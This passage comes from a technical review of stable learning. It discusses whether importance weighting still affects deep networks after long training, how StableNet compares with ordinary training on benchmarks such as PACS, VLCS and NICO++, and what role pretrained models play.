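so a weight of 256 has the same effect as a margin that is smaller by ln 256, or about 5.5. This matters a great deal when margins are around 1, but hardly at all when they are around 100. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, further training can keep lowering the loss by increasing the margins, so the weights matter less and less. For linear models with separable data, the boundary converges to the one with the largest minimum margin, which depends on where the examples lie and not on their weights.

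Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, checked whether practical networks behave the same way. They trained networks to distinguish 5,000 cats from 5,000 dogs, with the relative weight of the two classes ranging from 1:256 to 256:1. The weights strongly affected the predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, the share of test images classified as dogs no longer had a clear relation to the weights. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models agreed on the label of a test image, while 78% of models that differed only in their random seed did so. (The first figure uses majority votes over nine seeds, which removes some of the randomness.)

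The effect of the weights also faded when Byrd and Lipton gave 5% of the training images the wrong label, and when they fine-tuned the language model BERT to recognise paraphrases. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, extended the result to weights that change during training, as in group DRO. With squared loss and more parameters than examples, a linear model can fit the data perfectly in many ways, but gradient descent can only move the parameters in directions given by the training examples. If those directions are linearly independent, gradient descent can reach exactly one perfect fit, and weighting the examples changes only the path to it. In a demonstration with six images of digits, ordinary training, importance weighting and group DRO all ended at the same parameters.

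Zhai and colleagues prove a similar result for very wide networks. They also show that a penalty on large parameters does not avoid this if it is too weak to prevent an almost perfect fit. If the training loss falls below ε, the penalised, reweighted network's predictions differ from those of ordinary training by an amount of order √ε.

StableNet minimises a weighted average of losses, as do the methods these results address, but the theorems do not strictly cover it. They assume that the loss weights converge and that the network is so wide that its features hardly change during training, whereas StableNet computes new weights for every batch and relies on changing the features. The experiments used class or group weights, not weights chosen to make features independent. Even so, StableNet could have the same problem as group DRO had on CelebA, because a network that has memorised its rare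 examples learns little more from them, even if their weights are large.

### Keeping the weights effective

The objection depends on training for a long time with little regularisation. Byrd and Lipton found that weights kept some effect with an L2 penalty on the parameters, and in a ResNet with *batch normalisation*, which rescales features during training. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, did not preserve the effect. For BERT, the effects of the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes through the training data to settle, while developers normally fine-tune for three or four. A developer who stops then may therefore still benefit from the weights.

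StableNet's training meets several of these conditions. Zhang and colleagues trained for 30 passes on PACS and VLCS and 60 on NICO, with an L2 penalty and a network that uses batch normalisation. This makes it plausible that the weights caused at least some of the reported gains. But how much the weights matter then depends on the stopping time and the penalty, which developers choose for other reasons. Byrd and Lipton ask how to set these to get the intended weighting. This is especially hard in stable learning, because there are no data from the test distributions to tune them on. It would be useful to train StableNet for far longer than usual and see whether its lead over ordinary training disappears.

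In *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later analysed in more detail how weights affect both the course of training and the final accuracy. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the benefit of weighting over a finite training run depends on how the weights affect the margin and how well they balance the training and test distributions.

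Byrd and Lipton found that removing examples from one class did alter a network's final predictions, because it changes which examples the network has to fit. This is a reason to select a balanced subset, as in balance-subsampled prediction, rather than weight the whole data set, although selection discards data.

Another option is to change the loss. Zhai and colleagues describe one that shrinks as a power of the margin, such as 1/m², instead of exponentially. A weight of 256 then gives

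256/m² = 1/(m/16)²

which has the same effect as a margin 16 times smaller. The effect is proportional, so it does not fade as margins grow. The proof that this works covers linear classifiers.

### The record against ordinary training

The practical case for a method depends on whether it beats ERM in a fair comparison. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2021) questioned many earlier claims in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, which introduced the DomainBed benchmark. According to Zhai and colleagues, this study and a later benchmark of real-world shifts found that in most cases none of the methods tested improved on ERM. They add that early stopping did not change this in real applications. DomainBed came before StableNet, so its original results are evidence only about competing methods.

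Part of the difficulty is choosing settings and when to stop training. NICO++ compares choices made using only the training domains with choices made using the test domains. With ordinary training, using the test domains added 2.7 points of accuracy on PACS and 3.6 on VLCS, but only 0.4 on NICO++. A method can therefore gain several points on the older collections just from how these choices are made.

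StableNet originally led by 4.8 points on PACS and 5.2 on VLCS, but by only 1.2 and 1.1 points on the two NICO++ splits. Repeated runs on NICO++ varied by about 0.1 points or less, so the smaller lead is probably not due to chance. The two papers used different networks and images, so their results can't be compared directly, but NICO++ leaves less room for favourable selection. StableNet's leads on NICO++ are also small compared with the six to seven points that separate it from networks trained on the test domains.

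Yu and colleagues wrote in the 2025 ODP-Bench paper that no current algorithm significantly improves on ERM. They based this judgement on earlier studies, including that of Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, and not on their own experiments. It carries some weight because it comes from the group that developed StableNet. It does not rule out gains of a point or so on particular data sets, or larger gains where a misleading correlation is strong.

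ODP-Bench tests how well ten methods predict an existing model's accuracy on unlabelled images from a new distribution, using 1,444 trained models and 29 test data sets. The methods did well when the images were artificially corrupted, such as by added noise, but generally failed on natural shifts. Developers therefore cannot yet rely on them to predict where a model's accuracy will drop.

Stable learning is meant to reduce the spread in accuracy across test distributions, but few of these studies measure it. The 2019 NICO paper and the StableNet paper report accuracies for separate tests and averages, but no measure of spread. Benchmarks with rare groups, such as Waterbirds, report worst-group accuracy. NICO++ reports both the spread and the accuracy in each domain, which also shows the worst case. Its mixed result for StableNet is therefore more relevant to the method's aim than the larger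 gains in average accuracy reported elsewhere.

### Large pretrained models

Pretraining is another possible response to the objection to sample weights. In Zhai and colleagues' theory, the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point but not on those weights. They therefore suggest improving the starting point by pretraining on large data sets, and adding more training examples.

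A better starting point could raise accuracy everywhere without making it more even in any interesting sense. Errors cannot be negative, so for K test environments

stability error ≤ √K × average error

If the average error across four environments is 2%, the stability error is at most 4 points, however unevenly the errors are spread. A strong pretrained model can therefore have a small stability error just because it makes few errors. Comparing the error in the worst environment with the average error helps to distinguish this from accuracy that has become more even across environments.

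There is little evidence that pretraining evens out accuracy. ODP-Bench includes networks with several kinds of pretraining, among them CLIP, which learns from images paired with text. These networks could help show whether it does, but the benchmark uses them to test predictions of accuracy. On tabular data, pretraining did not solve the problem in a simulation by Kim and colleagues, where TabPFN-3's error in the worst group was twice its average error.
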